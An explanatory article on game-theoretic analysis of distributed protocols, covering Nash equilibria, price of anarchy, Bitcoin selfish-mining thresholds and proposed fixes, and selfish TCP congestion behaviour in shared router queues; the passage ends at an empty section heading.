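# Nash equilibrium in protocol design: instability and inefficiency in distributed systems

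## Protocols as games: selfish participants and Nash equilibrium

A distributed protocol is a set of rules that separately run computers follow to exchange messages and carry out a common task. Internet routing, file sharing and digital currencies all work this way. Designers have mostly assumed that a computer either follows the rules or breaks down. But its owner may also change the software, for example to send data faster than the rules allow or to download files without uploading any. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to test whether a protocol is vulnerable to this. If no participant (an independently controlled computer or its owner) can gain by breaking the rules while everyone else follows them, then following them is a Nash equilibrium. If some participant can gain, selfish behaviour may overload the system, split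 it or keep it from reaching a stable state.

Nobody can force an independent owner to run the standard software. *Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), the official account of how Internet standards are made, describes a loose collaboration of autonomous networks that depends on "voluntary adherence to open protocols". Mark Nottingham, a veteran of web standards work, repeats engineers' stock reply to newcomers who expect enforcement: "There are no standards police." A protocol may include penalties, but other independent participants have to impose them, and must first establish that something went wrong. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) separates misconduct that leaves proof from misconduct that leaves none. A computer that signs a promise to store a file, then signs and returns the wrong data, has supplied proof of its own misconduct.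 If it simply fails to reply, outsiders have only one party's word against the other's.

### From rules to a game

To treat a protocol as a game, an analyst lists the participants, the behaviours open to each, what each knows when choosing, and the payoff each receives from every combination of choices. One of the possible behaviours is the prescribed behaviour, which is the one the protocol specifies. Any other is a deviation, and it is profitable if it raises the deviator's own payoff. Payoffs need not be money. Aiyer and colleagues count processor time, storage, bandwidth, electricity and the threat of fines as costs, and access to other people's storage or network capacity as benefits. The simplest models assume complete information, meaning that everyone knows who the others are, what they can do and what each would get from any outcome. Real participants seldom know each other's costs,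 so some designers aim for an ex post equilibrium, in which the prescribed behaviour stays a best response whatever that private information turns out to be.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every player's strategy brings the highest payoff obtainable against the strategies of the rest. In symbols, let sᵢ* be player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ* the strategies of all the others, and uᵢ the payoff to i. The combination is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative sᵢ,

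uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*).

The inequality covers only a player who deviates alone, so a coalition whose members deviate together may still gain. A protocol can also be an equilibrium when a participant would do exactly as well by deviating, so Aiyer and colleagues have to assume that such participants follow the protocol because changing it takes effort.

For example, two computers, A and B, might each need the other to relay its messages. Relaying lowers the relayer's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If both relay, each has a payoff of 2. If only A relays, A's payoff is −1 and B's is 3. The table lists A's payoff first in each pair.

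| | B relays | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A relays** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the protocol tells both computers to relay. If B relays, A gets 2 by relaying and 3 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets −1 by relaying and 0 by refusing. A therefore refuses either way, and so does B. Mutual refusal is the only equilibrium, although it gives each computer 0 and mutual relaying would give each 2. *Game Theory in Wireless Networks* (Felegyhazi and Hubaux, 2006) analyses the same situation between two radio devices as the Forwarder's Dilemma, with a reward of 1 and a small cost c. Making the messages more valuable does not help, because refusing saves A the cost of relaying and does not change what A receives from B. Refusing is better for A whenever that cost is above zero.

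Relaying can become an equilibrium if the computers may meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that each computer relays until the other refuses once, after which it refuses permanently. Steady relaying then has an expected total payoff of 2/(1 − δ), while refusing brings 3 at once and nothing afterwards, so relaying is at least as good whenever δ is at least 1/3. This works only if each computer can tell that the other refused, and if a refuser cannot come back under a new name. Aiyer and colleagues, who use a similar withdrawal of service in their system, restrict it to groups with controlled membership, such as the residents of a dormitory. Whether a protocol is an equilibrium can therefore depend on conditions outside its rules of conduct.

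The behaviour that the relay rule prescribes is not an equilibrium. Bitcoin's mining rules have the same defect when a miner has enough computing power. Even when a system has many equilibria, its participants may settle on a wasteful one or never settle.

### Equilibria that waste

*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), a revision of a 1999 paper, proposed measuring the waste by the price of anarchy, the ratio between the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium and the cost of the best achievable outcome. In its simplest case, two senders each have one unit of traffic to send over two identical links to the destination. The delay on a link equals the traffic on it, and the cost to the system is the load on the busier link.

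The best arrangement puts one sender on each link, so the busier link has a load of 1. This is an equilibrium, since a sender who switched would face a delay of 2. Choosing links by coin toss is also an equilibrium, because each sender then expects a delay of 1.5 on either link and can't do better. The two senders choose the same link half the time, so the expected load on the busier link is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5, and the price of anarchy is 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that on two identical links it never exceeds 3/2, however many senders there are. With m links the worst case grows without limit, though very slowly, in proportion to log m / log log m. They acknowledge that real delays rise faster than in proportion to traffic. The waste can be far larger in other settings, as when selfish senders share the queue of a single router.

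The price of stability compares the *best* equilibrium with the best achievable outcome. In the two-link example it is 1, because the best achievable outcome is itself an equilibrium. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, argue that this is the natural measure where a protocol exists, because the protocol in effect proposes an arrangement that each user can accept or abandon, and its designer can propose the best equilibrium.

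The worst and best equilibria can differ greatly in cost. Anshelevich and colleagues study users who split the cost of each link equally among those using it. Suppose 100 users choose between a link that costs 1 in total and a link that costs 100. If all of them use the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody gains by moving, and this equilibrium costs 100 times the optimum. They also proved that every game of this kind has an equilibrium that costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times the optimum for k users, or about 5.2 times for 100 users.

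Even the best equilibrium can cost more than the cheapest arrangement. Suppose three users can either split the cost of a shared path equally, 1.01 in total, or use private paths costing 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively. The total is lowest when all three share, paying about 0.337 each. But the third user saves a little by switching to the private path that costs 1/3. The other two then pay 0.505 each, so the second switches to the path that costs 1/2. The first would now pay 1.01 alone, so they switch too. The total rises to about 1.83, and this is the only equilibrium.

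A designer who relies on the price of stability counts on participants to start from the proposed equilibrium, but other outcomes may also be stable. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, by Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern, gives an example. If a common task requires messages and sending one lowers the sender's utility, then it is an equilibrium for no one to send any, because no participant gains by being the only sender.

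### Play that never settles

Some games have no equilibrium in which each player makes one definite choice. In the Jamming Game of Felegyhazi and Hubaux, a sender picks one of two radio channels and a jammer picks one to block. If the channels match, the sender wants to switch, and if they differ, the jammer does. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, and in this game each player picks a channel by tossing a coin. Such an equilibrium is of little use where computers have to settle on one definite choice, such as a route.

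Participants can also fail to reach an equilibrium that exists. Suppose two computers each use one of two message formats, and each does better when the formats match. Both using the same format is an equilibrium, whichever format it is. If they start with different formats and take turns updating, the first to update ends the mismatch. If they always update at the same time, they swap formats every time and never match.

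Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues proved in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (2015) that the same hazard exists in any game where each player always has a single best response and there are two or more pure equilibria (those in which no player randomizes). In such a game, some timing of the updates keeps the players changing their choices forever, even though every player keeps getting turns and no computer or connection fails. The result also holds for players who react to any fixed number of recent states and ignore their own past choices. It shows that such a timing exists, but not that it is likely. In the two-format case, a slight accidental delay on one side is enough to stop the swapping.

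The order of moves matters a good deal. In the cost-sharing game of Anshelevich and colleagues, users move one at a time and always reach an equilibrium. Every move that benefits the mover also lowers a single overall quantity, the potential, which cannot keep falling forever because there are finitely many arrangements.

### Broken computers and selfish owners

Distributed computing has its own, older way of thinking about misbehaviour. According to Abraham and colleagues, researchers on fault tolerance divide computers into good and bad, and guarantee a result as long as the number of bad ones stays below some bound, typically a third or a half of the total. Faults differ in severity. A computer with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more, while one with an omission fault leaves out some of its messages. A computer with a Byzantine fault can do anything, including coordinating with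 others to send false messages, and may act against its own interest.

Aiyer and colleagues explain that Byzantine tolerance does not take care of selfishness, even though it allows for every possible deviation, because its guarantee holds only while the number of deviating participants stays within a bound. If a deviation benefits one participant, it may well benefit all of them. A protocol that withstands 33 computers behaving arbitrarily out of 100 can still fail when all 100 deviate in the same way for a small gain. The conclusions of an analysis that assumes only selfishness may also fail to hold if even one misconfigured machine does something that benefits nobody.

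Their answer was a model with three classes of computer. Byzantine computers may behave arbitrarily, rational ones deviate from the protocol if and only if doing so raises their net benefit, and altruistic ones follow it even when doing so leaves them worse off. *SNARE* (2026), a design for getting computers to agree on a single value, still uses a similar scheme, with Byzantine, rational and correct players.

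A protocol is naive if its designer assumed that participants either obey or fail at random, and never checked that obeying is in their interest. *Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Soria-Comas and Ciobotaru, 2015) gives the example of TCP, the Internet's main transport protocol, which requires senders to slow down when the network is congested. In its illustration, two senders who both slow down get 2 units of bandwidth each. If one ignores the rule, it gets 3 and the other gets 1, so both obeying is not a Nash equilibrium.

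The designer of an equilibrium-robust protocol shows that the prescribed behaviour is an equilibrium under stated assumptions, which often amount to a condition on prices. *SettleFL* (2026), for example, uses a blockchain to pay people who jointly train a machine-learning model. One party, the aggregator, posts the rewards, and participants can challenge a false posting. Honest conduct by everyone is a Nash equilibrium if the penalty on a cheating aggregator exceeds the fee for a challenge. Aiyer and colleagues also recognise a looser goal, in which rational participants may take shortcuts as long as no shortcut can break the system's guarantees.

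### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Aiyer and colleagues insist on proving that a protocol is an equilibrium because a proof covers every strategy the model allows, while testing covers only the known attacks a designer tries. Proving that a protocol is *not* an equilibrium is easier, because a single profitable deviation is enough. Both conclusions depend on the payoffs in the model. If real participants want something else, the theorem is still true but no longer predicts their behavior.

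Laboratory experiments run real software, with the delays, lost messages and bugs that models leave out. They can measure how much a participant gains from a given deviation and how much everyone else loses. Finding no profitable deviation is weaker evidence, because the experimenter may not have thought of the right one.

Measurements of a running network show how people behave, but usually not why. Abraham and colleagues cite studies of Gnutella, a file-sharing network, in which almost 70 percent of users shared no files, which is consistent with selfish behavior. The remaining users shared files with no obvious return, and the figures don't distinguish generous users from those who never changed the default settings.

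An incident report can establish that a deviation or breakdown happened outside the laboratory, and often how. It doesn't show how common such incidents are, and if the person who deviated wanted publicity or sabotage, it provides little evidence about whether deviating is profitable. Comparing a network before and after a rule change comes closer to isolating the effect of incentives, because much of the network stays the same. But prices, membership and software may also change in the same weeks, and participants who know the date in advance can adjust before it arrives.

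## Proof that a protocol rewards deviation: Bitcoin mining

*Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) proved that following Bitcoin's rules is not a Nash equilibrium by describing a profitable deviation, which many people had assumed did not exist. The 2018 revision points to an earlier analysis by Kroll, Davey and Felten, who had argued that following the rules was a Nash equilibrium. Their analysis left out the option of finding a block and keeping it secret.

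### How mining works

Bitcoin's participants keep a shared public record of payments, called the blockchain. It consists of blocks of transactions, and each block contains the identifier of the previous one. To add a block, a participant has to solve a puzzle called proof of work. The participant runs the block's contents and an arbitrary number through a hash function, which turns any input into a seemingly random number, and tries new arbitrary numbers until the result falls below a set target. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so a participant who makes 10 percent of all the guesses finds about 10 percent of the blocks.

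Participants who do this guessing are called miners, and the fraction of the guessing a miner does is its hash-rate share, α. A miner who produces a block receives new bitcoins and the fees from the block's transactions. A small miner may wait years for a block, so most miners join pools, whose members work together and split the proceeds. The analysis treats a pool with a single manager as one participant.

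Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, each participant's software resets the puzzle's difficulty so that the chain grows by one block every ten minutes on average. The puzzle becomes easier if miners leave and harder if they join.

Two miners sometimes add different blocks after the same predecessor, which splits the chain into branches. Under the protocol, miners should extend the longest branch they know of, or the one they heard of first if branches are equally long. Once one branch gets ahead, miners abandon the other, and its blocks become orphans that earn their miners nothing. New blocks spread in seconds, so accidental splits were rare when Eyal and Sirer wrote, about one for every 60 blocks. If all miners publish their blocks at once, a miner with a share α of the hash rate gets a share α of the rewards.

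### Withholding a block

Eyal and Sirer called their deviation selfish mining. A pool mines as usual but chooses when to publish its blocks, while everyone else follows the rules. The pool's choice depends only on its lead, the number of blocks by which its secret branch is longer than the public one.

| Pool's lead | If the pool finds the next block | If another miner finds the next block |
|---|---|---|
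| None | Keep it secret; the lead becomes 1 | Accept it and mine on top of it |
| 1 | Keep it secret; the lead becomes 2 | Publish the secret block at once, which creates a tie |
| Tie between two published blocks | Publish it and win both blocks | The tie ends, in one of two ways described below |
| 2 | Keep it secret; the lead becomes 3 | Publish both secret blocks and win both |
| 3 or more | Keep it secret; the lead grows by 1 | Publish one secret block; the lead shrinks by 1 |

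The pool can lose a block only in a tie, which the next block settles. The pool finds that block with probability α and earns two blocks. Otherwise, the result depends on the tie-breaking share γ, the fraction of the other miners that extend the pool's block. With probability γ(1 − α), another miner extends the pool's block, and the pool and that miner earn one block each. With probability (1 − γ)(1 − α), another miner extends the competing block, and the pool's block becomes an orphan.

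A two-block lead removes that risk. Suppose the pool has two secret blocks when another miner publishes one. The pool publishes both, which makes its branch one block longer, so everyone else switches to it and the other miner's block becomes an orphan. If the pool waited for another rival block, it would be back in a tie.

When the pool is five blocks ahead, it publishes one of its blocks each time the other miners find one and keeps the rest secret. Meanwhile, the other miners work on blocks that will be orphaned. Because the pool has less than half the hash rate, its lead eventually shrinks, and it publishes the rest of its branch when it is only one block ahead.

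Eyal and Sirer worked out how often the pool is in each of these states and how many blocks each outcome adds to the final chain. The pool's share of that chain is

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

for α up to one half. Selfish mining is profitable when R is greater than α. That condition simplifies to γ(1 − 2α) > 1 − 3α, or

α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

If the other miners never extend the pool's block in a tie (γ = 0), the pool needs more than a third of the hash rate to gain from withholding blocks. If they split evenly (γ = 1/2), it needs more than a quarter. If they all extend the pool's block (γ = 1), withholding carries no risk, and a pool of any size gains. Eyal and Sirer also simulated 1,000 miners with equal hash rate, some in a selfish pool, and the results matched the formula.

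*On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (2014) credits Bahack with inventing a version of the strategy independently.

### Where the gain comes from

Selfish mining wastes some of the pool's own blocks and, if the pool is large enough, a greater proportion of everyone else's. It does not help the pool find more blocks. A tutorial by Eyal and Sirer (2014) summarizes the strategy as "Risk some work, others waste a lot". The figures below come from their equations with γ = 0 and are per 100 blocks that the whole network finds.

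| Pool's hash-rate share α | Pool's blocks: found, then kept | Others' blocks: found, then kept | Pool's share of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30, then 21.5 | 70, then 57.3 | 27.3% |
| 0.35 | 35, then 27.6 | 65, then 47.6 | 36.7% |
| 0.40 | 40, then 34.1 | 60, then 36.4 | 48.4% |

With 30 percent of the hash rate, the pool loses 28 percent of its blocks and the other miners lose 18 percent of theirs, so the pool would do better to follow the rules. With 35 percent, the pool loses 21 percent and the others lose 27 percent. With 40 percent, the others lose almost 40 percent of their blocks, and the pool ends up with nearly half the chain.

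In all three rows the pool keeps fewer blocks than it found, so at first it earns less than it would by following the rules. With a share of 0.35, it earns 27.6 blocks in the time it would have earned 35, a loss of about a fifth. The chain meanwhile grows at about three quarters of its normal speed, so the next difficulty adjustment makes the puzzle easier. The chain then returns to one block every ten minutes, and the pool collects 36.7 of every 100 blocks added instead of 35, a gain of about 5 percent. *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024), a literature review, also notes that selfish mining brings no benefit before an adjustment.

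This is why models of selfish mining measure payoff as a share of the final chain rather than a number of blocks. This measure suits a miner who stays through many difficulty adjustments, but it would overstate the gain for one who planned to leave within a month.

### Why others might join

Eyal and Sirer expected a successful selfish pool to grow. Above the threshold, its share of the chain rises faster than its share of the hash rate, so each member earns more as the pool expands. With γ = 0, a unit of computing power in a pool with 0.35 of the hash rate earns about 1.05 times what it would earn if everyone followed the rules, while a unit outside the pool earns 0.97 times that amount. For a pool with 0.40 of the hash rate, the figures are 1.21 and 0.86. Outsiders therefore want to join, and existing members want to let them in.

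Once the pool has a majority, it no longer needs selfish mining. It can ignore everyone else's blocks, build a longer chain and collect all the rewards. Eyal and Sirer called this the collapse of Bitcoin as a decentralised currency, although they recognised that the coins might keep some value. Their 2018 revision is more cautious. It describes growth towards a majority and names several things that could give the pool one, such as members who want to sabotage the currency.

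The argument assumes that miners care only about their income in bitcoins and that the deviation does not lower the coin's price. Eyal and Sirer acknowledged that some miners might refuse to join out of fairness or concern for the system, but guessed that such miners were few. The predicted rush to join has not happened on Bitcoin. Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026), in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining*, note that observers have seen little selfish mining there in over sixteen years, although statistical searches have found signs of it on some smaller chains.

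The size a pool needs depends heavily on γ, which the pool may be able to raise. Eyal and Sirer suggested that a pool could connect many non-mining computers to the network to detect a rival's block early and spread the pool's own block instead. They argued that with enough of these computers, γ would approach 1 and the threshold would approach zero. To counter this, they proposed that a miner who learns of two equally long branches should choose between them at random. This sets γ to one half and the threshold to a quarter, and miners can adopt the change one at a time.

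### Better deviations and lower thresholds

Eyal and Sirer's threshold is the point at which their particular deviation becomes profitable. Other deviations might still be profitable below it, and finding out whether any are requires a search over everything a miner could do.

*Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar, 2015) reports a computer search for the deviator's best strategy. The search tracks the lengths of the two branches since they split and whether a tie is still possible. At each step the deviator can give up and accept the public branch, publish enough blocks to overtake it, publish just enough to tie, or wait. The deviator wants to maximise its share of all blocks in the chain, but standard methods for step-by-step decisions cannot maximise a ratio directly. Sapirshtein and colleagues therefore guessed a value ρ for the best achievable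 share and solved an ordinary problem in which each of the deviator's blocks in the chain counts for 1 − ρ and each of the others' counts for −ρ. If the best strategy in that problem averages exactly zero, the guess was right.

The best strategies differ from selfish mining mainly in when the miner abandons its branch. A selfish miner does so as soon as it falls behind, but a miner who has just lost a tie has a block at stake and may do better to keep mining for a while in the hope of catching up. The improvement is small. No strategy can earn more than α/(1 − α) of the chain, because at best each of the deviator's blocks replaces one of the others'. With a share of 0.35 that limit is about 54 percent, and the deviator reaches it only if it wins every tie.

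Random tie-breaking protects Bitcoin slightly less than Eyal and Sirer had thought. Sapirshtein and colleagues found that under this rule some miners with less than a quarter of the hash rate can still profit from deviating. The rule limits the largest deviators but helps medium-sized ones. Under the first-heard rule, a deviator who catches up late gains nothing by publishing, because everyone else already has the rival block. If miners choose at random, half of them mine on the late block.

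In *Blockchain Mining Games* (2016), Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues looked for a hash-rate share below which no deviation pays. According to Mueller-Frank and colleagues, the paper proved that following the rules is an equilibrium if no miner has more than 0.308 of the hash rate, in a simplified game where every discovery is public knowledge at once and a miner can build only one block at each height of the chain. The paper's upper bound, above which the rules are not an equilibrium, was 0.455. Selfish mining pays above one third even when γ = 0, so the uncertainty in that case lay between 0.308 and 0.333.

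In *Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining* (July 2026), Sakurai, Nakai and Shudo closed most of that gap. They allow a miner to choose among many more actions and to put only part of its computing power into deviating. They also split the tie-breaking share into γ⁺, which applies when other miners catch up with a deviator who was ahead or level, and γ⁻, which applies when the deviator catches up from behind.

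For the lower bound, Sakurai and colleagues try to assign a value to every possible situation so that no action raises the deviator's expected surplus above that value. The surplus is the number of blocks the deviator wins minus its fair share of the chain's growth. If such an assignment exists for a given share of mining power, no strategy can beat following the rules at that share or any smaller one. For the upper bound, they calculate the exact share at which certain deviations, including selfish mining, become profitable. Across a million combinations of γ⁻ and γ⁺, the two bounds differ by at most 0.00000025.

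Their formulas give the following thresholds:

| γ⁺ | γ⁻ | Selfish mining pays above | The best deviation pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.329 |
| ¼ | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| ½ | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| ½ | ½ | 0.250 | 0.232 |

The second and third rows apply to the first-heard rule, under which no miners switch to a late block. The last row applies to random tie-breaking, where the threshold is 0.232, lower than the 0.25 that Eyal and Sirer calculated.

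Network delays lower the thresholds further. Sakurai and colleagues treat delay as a loss of some of the other miners' blocks. If one in 60 of those blocks is lost, the first threshold in the table falls from about 0.329 to 0.326. Sapirshtein and colleagues modelled delay itself and found that the threshold disappears, so a miner of any size has some strategy that earns more than following the rules. Small miners would deviate only occasionally. On that model, Bitcoin's rules are strictly speaking never an equilibrium, and the important question is how much a deviator gains.

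### When blocks differ in value

These thresholds assume that every block is worth the same. Bitcoin's fixed reward, now 3.125 bitcoins a block, halves every four years, so fees may come to make up more of a miner's income. Fees build up while miners search, so a block found half an hour after the previous one contains much more in fees than one found within seconds.

Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues (2016) studied a version of Bitcoin that pays miners only in fees. Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, in *Selfish Mining Under General Stochastic Rewards* (2025), describe the cutoff strategy that came out of that work. The deviator withholds a new block if it is worth less than a chosen amount and otherwise publishes it immediately, because withholding a block risks losing its reward. A miner can also leave some fees unclaimed to give others a reason to build on its block, which Carlsten and colleagues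 called undercutting.

Fees can also jump suddenly. On 22 August 2024, the launch of a service called Babylon set off a rush to get transactions into the chain, and fees rose from 0.14 bitcoins in one block to 9.5 in the next. Fees stayed high for seven blocks, and the fixed reward made up only about a quarter of miners' income from those blocks.

Bahrani and colleagues combined income from the fixed reward, fees that build up steadily, and occasional windfalls like the Babylon rush. They then calculated the hash-rate share at which the best cutoff strategy becomes profitable.

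| Income that miners consider | Threshold with γ = 0 | Threshold with γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward only | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Fixed reward and steady fees | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fixed reward, steady fees and windfalls | 0.18 | 0.09 |

In the bottom row, a miner with a tenth of the hash rate could profit by deviating. But the calculation assumes that the three sources are roughly equal. The fixed reward makes up nearly all the revenue from an ordinary Bitcoin block today, so the first row is closer to current conditions. The lower rows show what may happen as the fixed reward shrinks, if heavy demand for space in the chain keeps fees high. The calculation also covers only cutoff strategies, and a miner who could predict the next rush might earn more.

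### Inertial mining: a rule with a proof

In April 2026, Mueller-Frank and colleagues proposed inertial mining, a rule intended to be an equilibrium and to give the result Bitcoin was meant to give. As long as there is a single chain, miners behave as they do now. If someone publishes a rival branch, miners stay on their own branch until the rival is longer by at least a set margin, I blocks. Bitcoin's present rule, under which miners switch as soon as the rival is longer, is close to the case I = 1. The block format and the principle that the longest chain counts stay the same.

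By the theorem, if every miner has less than half the hash rate, a large enough margin I makes inertial mining a Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each miner's long-run share of the chain equals its share of the hash rate. The required margin grows as the largest miner's share of the hash rate approaches one half.

A margin defeats selfish mining because it makes an overtaking branch hard to build. If a deviator with 0.4 of the hash rate starts level with the others and mines its own branch, the chance that it ever gets six blocks ahead is (0.4/0.6)⁶, or about 9 percent, and the chance that it ever gets ten ahead is under 2 percent. Each time it fails, the deviator loses all the blocks on its branch.

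The harder part is showing that no other deviation is profitable, since a miner may split the chain anywhere and publish any of its blocks at any time. Mueller-Frank and colleagues do this by assigning each orphaned block of the other miners to one of the deviator's blocks, which they call its killer. They can do so because whenever another miner's block is orphaned, one of the deviator's irregularly mined blocks occupies the same height in the final chain.

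Suppose the network finds T blocks in all. Of these, X are the deviator's and end up in the final chain, and K are other miners' blocks that the deviator has killed. The others find about (1 − α)T blocks, so the deviator's share of the chain is about X / (X + (1 − α)T − K). This share is no greater than α if

αK + (1 − α)X ≤ α(1 − α)T.

Each of the T blocks therefore has a budget of α(1 − α). Mining by the rules contributes exactly this much per block, because the deviator finds a block with probability α and that block then counts for 1 − α. The proof shows that, if the margin is large enough, the deviator cannot raise a block's expected contribution above the budget by more than an amount that becomes negligible over time. A block that might orphan many others is also likely to be orphaned itself.

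The limit of one half cannot be raised, because a miner with more than half the hash rate can ignore everyone else's blocks and its own chain will eventually become the longest. Mueller-Frank and colleagues show that in this case the largest miner owns practically the whole chain in *every* equilibrium. Even below one half, the game has bad equilibria. If every miner works only on its own chain, nobody gains by changing alone, and the largest miner ends up with all the rewards. They consider this outcome unrealistic, since the other miners would leave, but it means that the theorem depends on miners starting from the recommended rule, just as the price of stability does.

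The model leaves out several things that matter in practice, including network outages, which can split the miners into two groups that each extend their own branch in good faith. Under the present rule, the next block usually settles such a split. Under inertial mining, two equal groups with branches of equal length would need I² blocks on average, or 36 blocks (about six hours) for a margin of I = 6. Mueller-Frank and colleagues suggest resolving single-block splits at random and believe the proof would still work, but they have not proved it. They also have not calculated how large I must be for a given hash-rate share, though they conjecture that a practical margin is enough unless the largest miner's share is very close to one half.

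The theorem also proves a limited kind of equilibrium. Two pools that together have more than half the hash rate may still gain by cooperating. It doesn't show that miners will want to keep to the margin once a rival branch has appeared, since a miner who expects the others to switch early would do better to switch with them.

*FruitChains* (Pass and Shi, 2017) redesigns the chain itself. Besides ordinary blocks, miners look for fruits, which are solutions to a much easier puzzle. Fruits contain the transactions and earn the rewards. If a block becomes an orphan, a later block can still include its fruits, so orphaning a rival's block no longer destroys the rival's income. Pass and Shi proved that no coalition with less than half the hash rate can gain more than a small fraction by deviating, and the designer can make that fraction smaller by spreading rewards over a longer stretch of the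 chain. Unlike the theorem on inertial mining, this result covers groups of miners, but it establishes only an approximate equilibrium. To adopt this design, Bitcoin would have to change its block format and the way it pays miners.

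## Proof that selfish play wastes capacity: shared router queues

A Bitcoin miner usually needs a large share of the hash rate to gain much by breaking the rules, but any computer sending data over the Internet can take capacity from others by ignoring TCP's rule about slowing down. If all senders ignore the rule, they lose much of the data they send.

### How TCP shares a link

Computers send data in packets, which routers pass from one link to the next. When packets arrive faster than the next link can carry them, they wait in the router's queue. The traditional design is the drop-tail queue, which accepts packets in order of arrival and discards new ones when it is full.

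TCP senders detect congestion from these losses. Each sender keeps a congestion window, which limits how many unacknowledged packets it may have in transit. While acknowledgements keep arriving, the sender enlarges its window by about one packet per round trip. When a packet is lost, the sender cuts the window roughly in half.

This procedure evens out differences between senders' windows. Suppose two senders have windows of 40 and 10 when the queue overflows. Both halve their windows, to 20 and 5, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 to 15. The windows then grow at the same rate, so the gap stays at 15 until the next overflow halves it again.

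In October 1986, before TCP had such a rule, throughput on a link between the University of California, Berkeley, and a laboratory 400 yards away fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40, according to lecture slides from Caltech (2011). Van Jacobson proposed TCP's congestion control in 1988.

The rule works only if all senders interpret losses the same way. A sender cannot see how many others share its link, so all senders have to calculate their fair share from the same signal with the same formula, as *Contracts* (2025) explains. Under Reno, an older version of TCP, a sender's rate settles in proportion to 1/√(loss rate). If the loss rate quadruples, each sender should halve its rate, but no router checks that it does.

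López, del Rey Almansa and colleagues (2005), in *A mathematical model for the TCP Tragedy of the Commons*, calculated how much a sender gains by ignoring the rule. In their simplest model, a link carries one packet per time slot, and the protocol gives each sender a slot in turn. A cheating sender can transmit in every slot, and the router picks at random among packets that arrive together. With ten obedient senders, each gets a tenth of the link. If one transmits in every slot, it gets 55 percent and the others get 5 percent each. If nine do so, the remaining obedient sender gets 1 percent but could get 10 percent by cheating too.

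When all ten cheat, each gets a tenth of the link again, so in this version nobody is worse off than at the start. The model leaves out the effects of lost packets.

### The window game

Chung and Pyrga (2009), in *Stochastic Stability in Internet Router Congestion Games*, study a model that includes this cost, the window game of Efraimidis and Tsavlidis. Each of n senders chooses a window w, here the number of packets it sends into a queue with room for C. If the total, W, is no more than C, every packet gets through. If W is larger, the queue keeps C packets at random, so every sender gets the same fraction C/W of its packets through. The payoff is the number of packets delivered minus g times the number dropped, where g measures how much a lost packet hurts. When the queue overflows, a sender's payoff is

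w(C/W) − g·w(1 − C/W) = (1 + g)C·w/W − g·w.

Let S be the number of packets that the other senders send, so that W = w + S. One more packet then changes the sender's payoff by about

(1 + g)C·S/W² − g.

The sender does best where this is zero, which means W² = (1 + g)C·S/g. If all senders choose the same window, S = (n − 1)w and W = nw, and the equation gives

w = (g + 1)C(n − 1)/(g n²).

Chung and Pyrga proved that this is the only equilibrium as long as g is at most n − 1.

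For example, if ten senders share a queue that holds 100 packets and g = 1, losing a packet hurts a sender as much as delivering one helps.

| Windows | Packets dropped | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| All ten send 10 | 0 of 100 | 10 each |
| One sends 44, the others 10 | 34 of 134 | 21.7 for the deviator, 4.9 for each of the others |
| All ten send 18 | 80 of 180 | 2 each |

The group does best when each sender sends 10 packets, but a sender can more than double its payoff by raising its window to 44. At the equilibrium, each sender sends 18 packets and loses 8, so it still delivers only 10.

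In general, each sender's equilibrium payoff is (1 + g)C/n², compared with C/n if everyone sent their fair share. The price of anarchy is therefore n/(g + 1), which is 5 in this example and would be 50 with a hundred senders. Sending a fair share is an equilibrium only if losing a packet lowers a sender's payoff by at least n − 1 times as much as delivering one raises it.

More capacity does not solve the problem in this model, because the fraction of packets dropped at equilibrium, 1 − [n/(n − 1)] × [g/(1 + g)], does not depend on the link's capacity C. With ten senders and g = 1, it is 44 percent at any link speed. Kelly, Floyd and Shenker had independently derived the same equilibrium in *Patterns of Congestion Collapse* (2003).

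That result depends on each extra packet being worth as much to the sender as the first. Kelly and colleagues also considered senders whose benefit grows with the logarithm of their throughput, so that each additional packet is worth less. Extra capacity does help with these senders. If each loss lowers such a sender's utility by 1 unit, ten senders have no reason to exceed their fair shares once the link carries at least 90 packets per second.

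On a single link, a high drop rate need not reduce the number of packets delivered. In the example, the queue passes on 100 packets whether senders offer 100 or 180. Capacity is wasted when a router drops packets that have already crossed a busy link, because they took the place of others that might have arrived. Kelly and colleagues call these dead packets. This waste cannot occur in a network where every path has at most one congested link.

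Real senders do not know how many others there are or how much room the queue has, so Chung and Pyrga also modelled senders who know only their own results. Each sender takes a random sample of its recent rounds and repeats the window that gave the highest payoff. Occasionally it tries a random window instead. As these random choices become rarer, the senders spend almost all their time at the equilibrium, so they waste capacity even without knowing about one another.

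### Senders with nothing to lose

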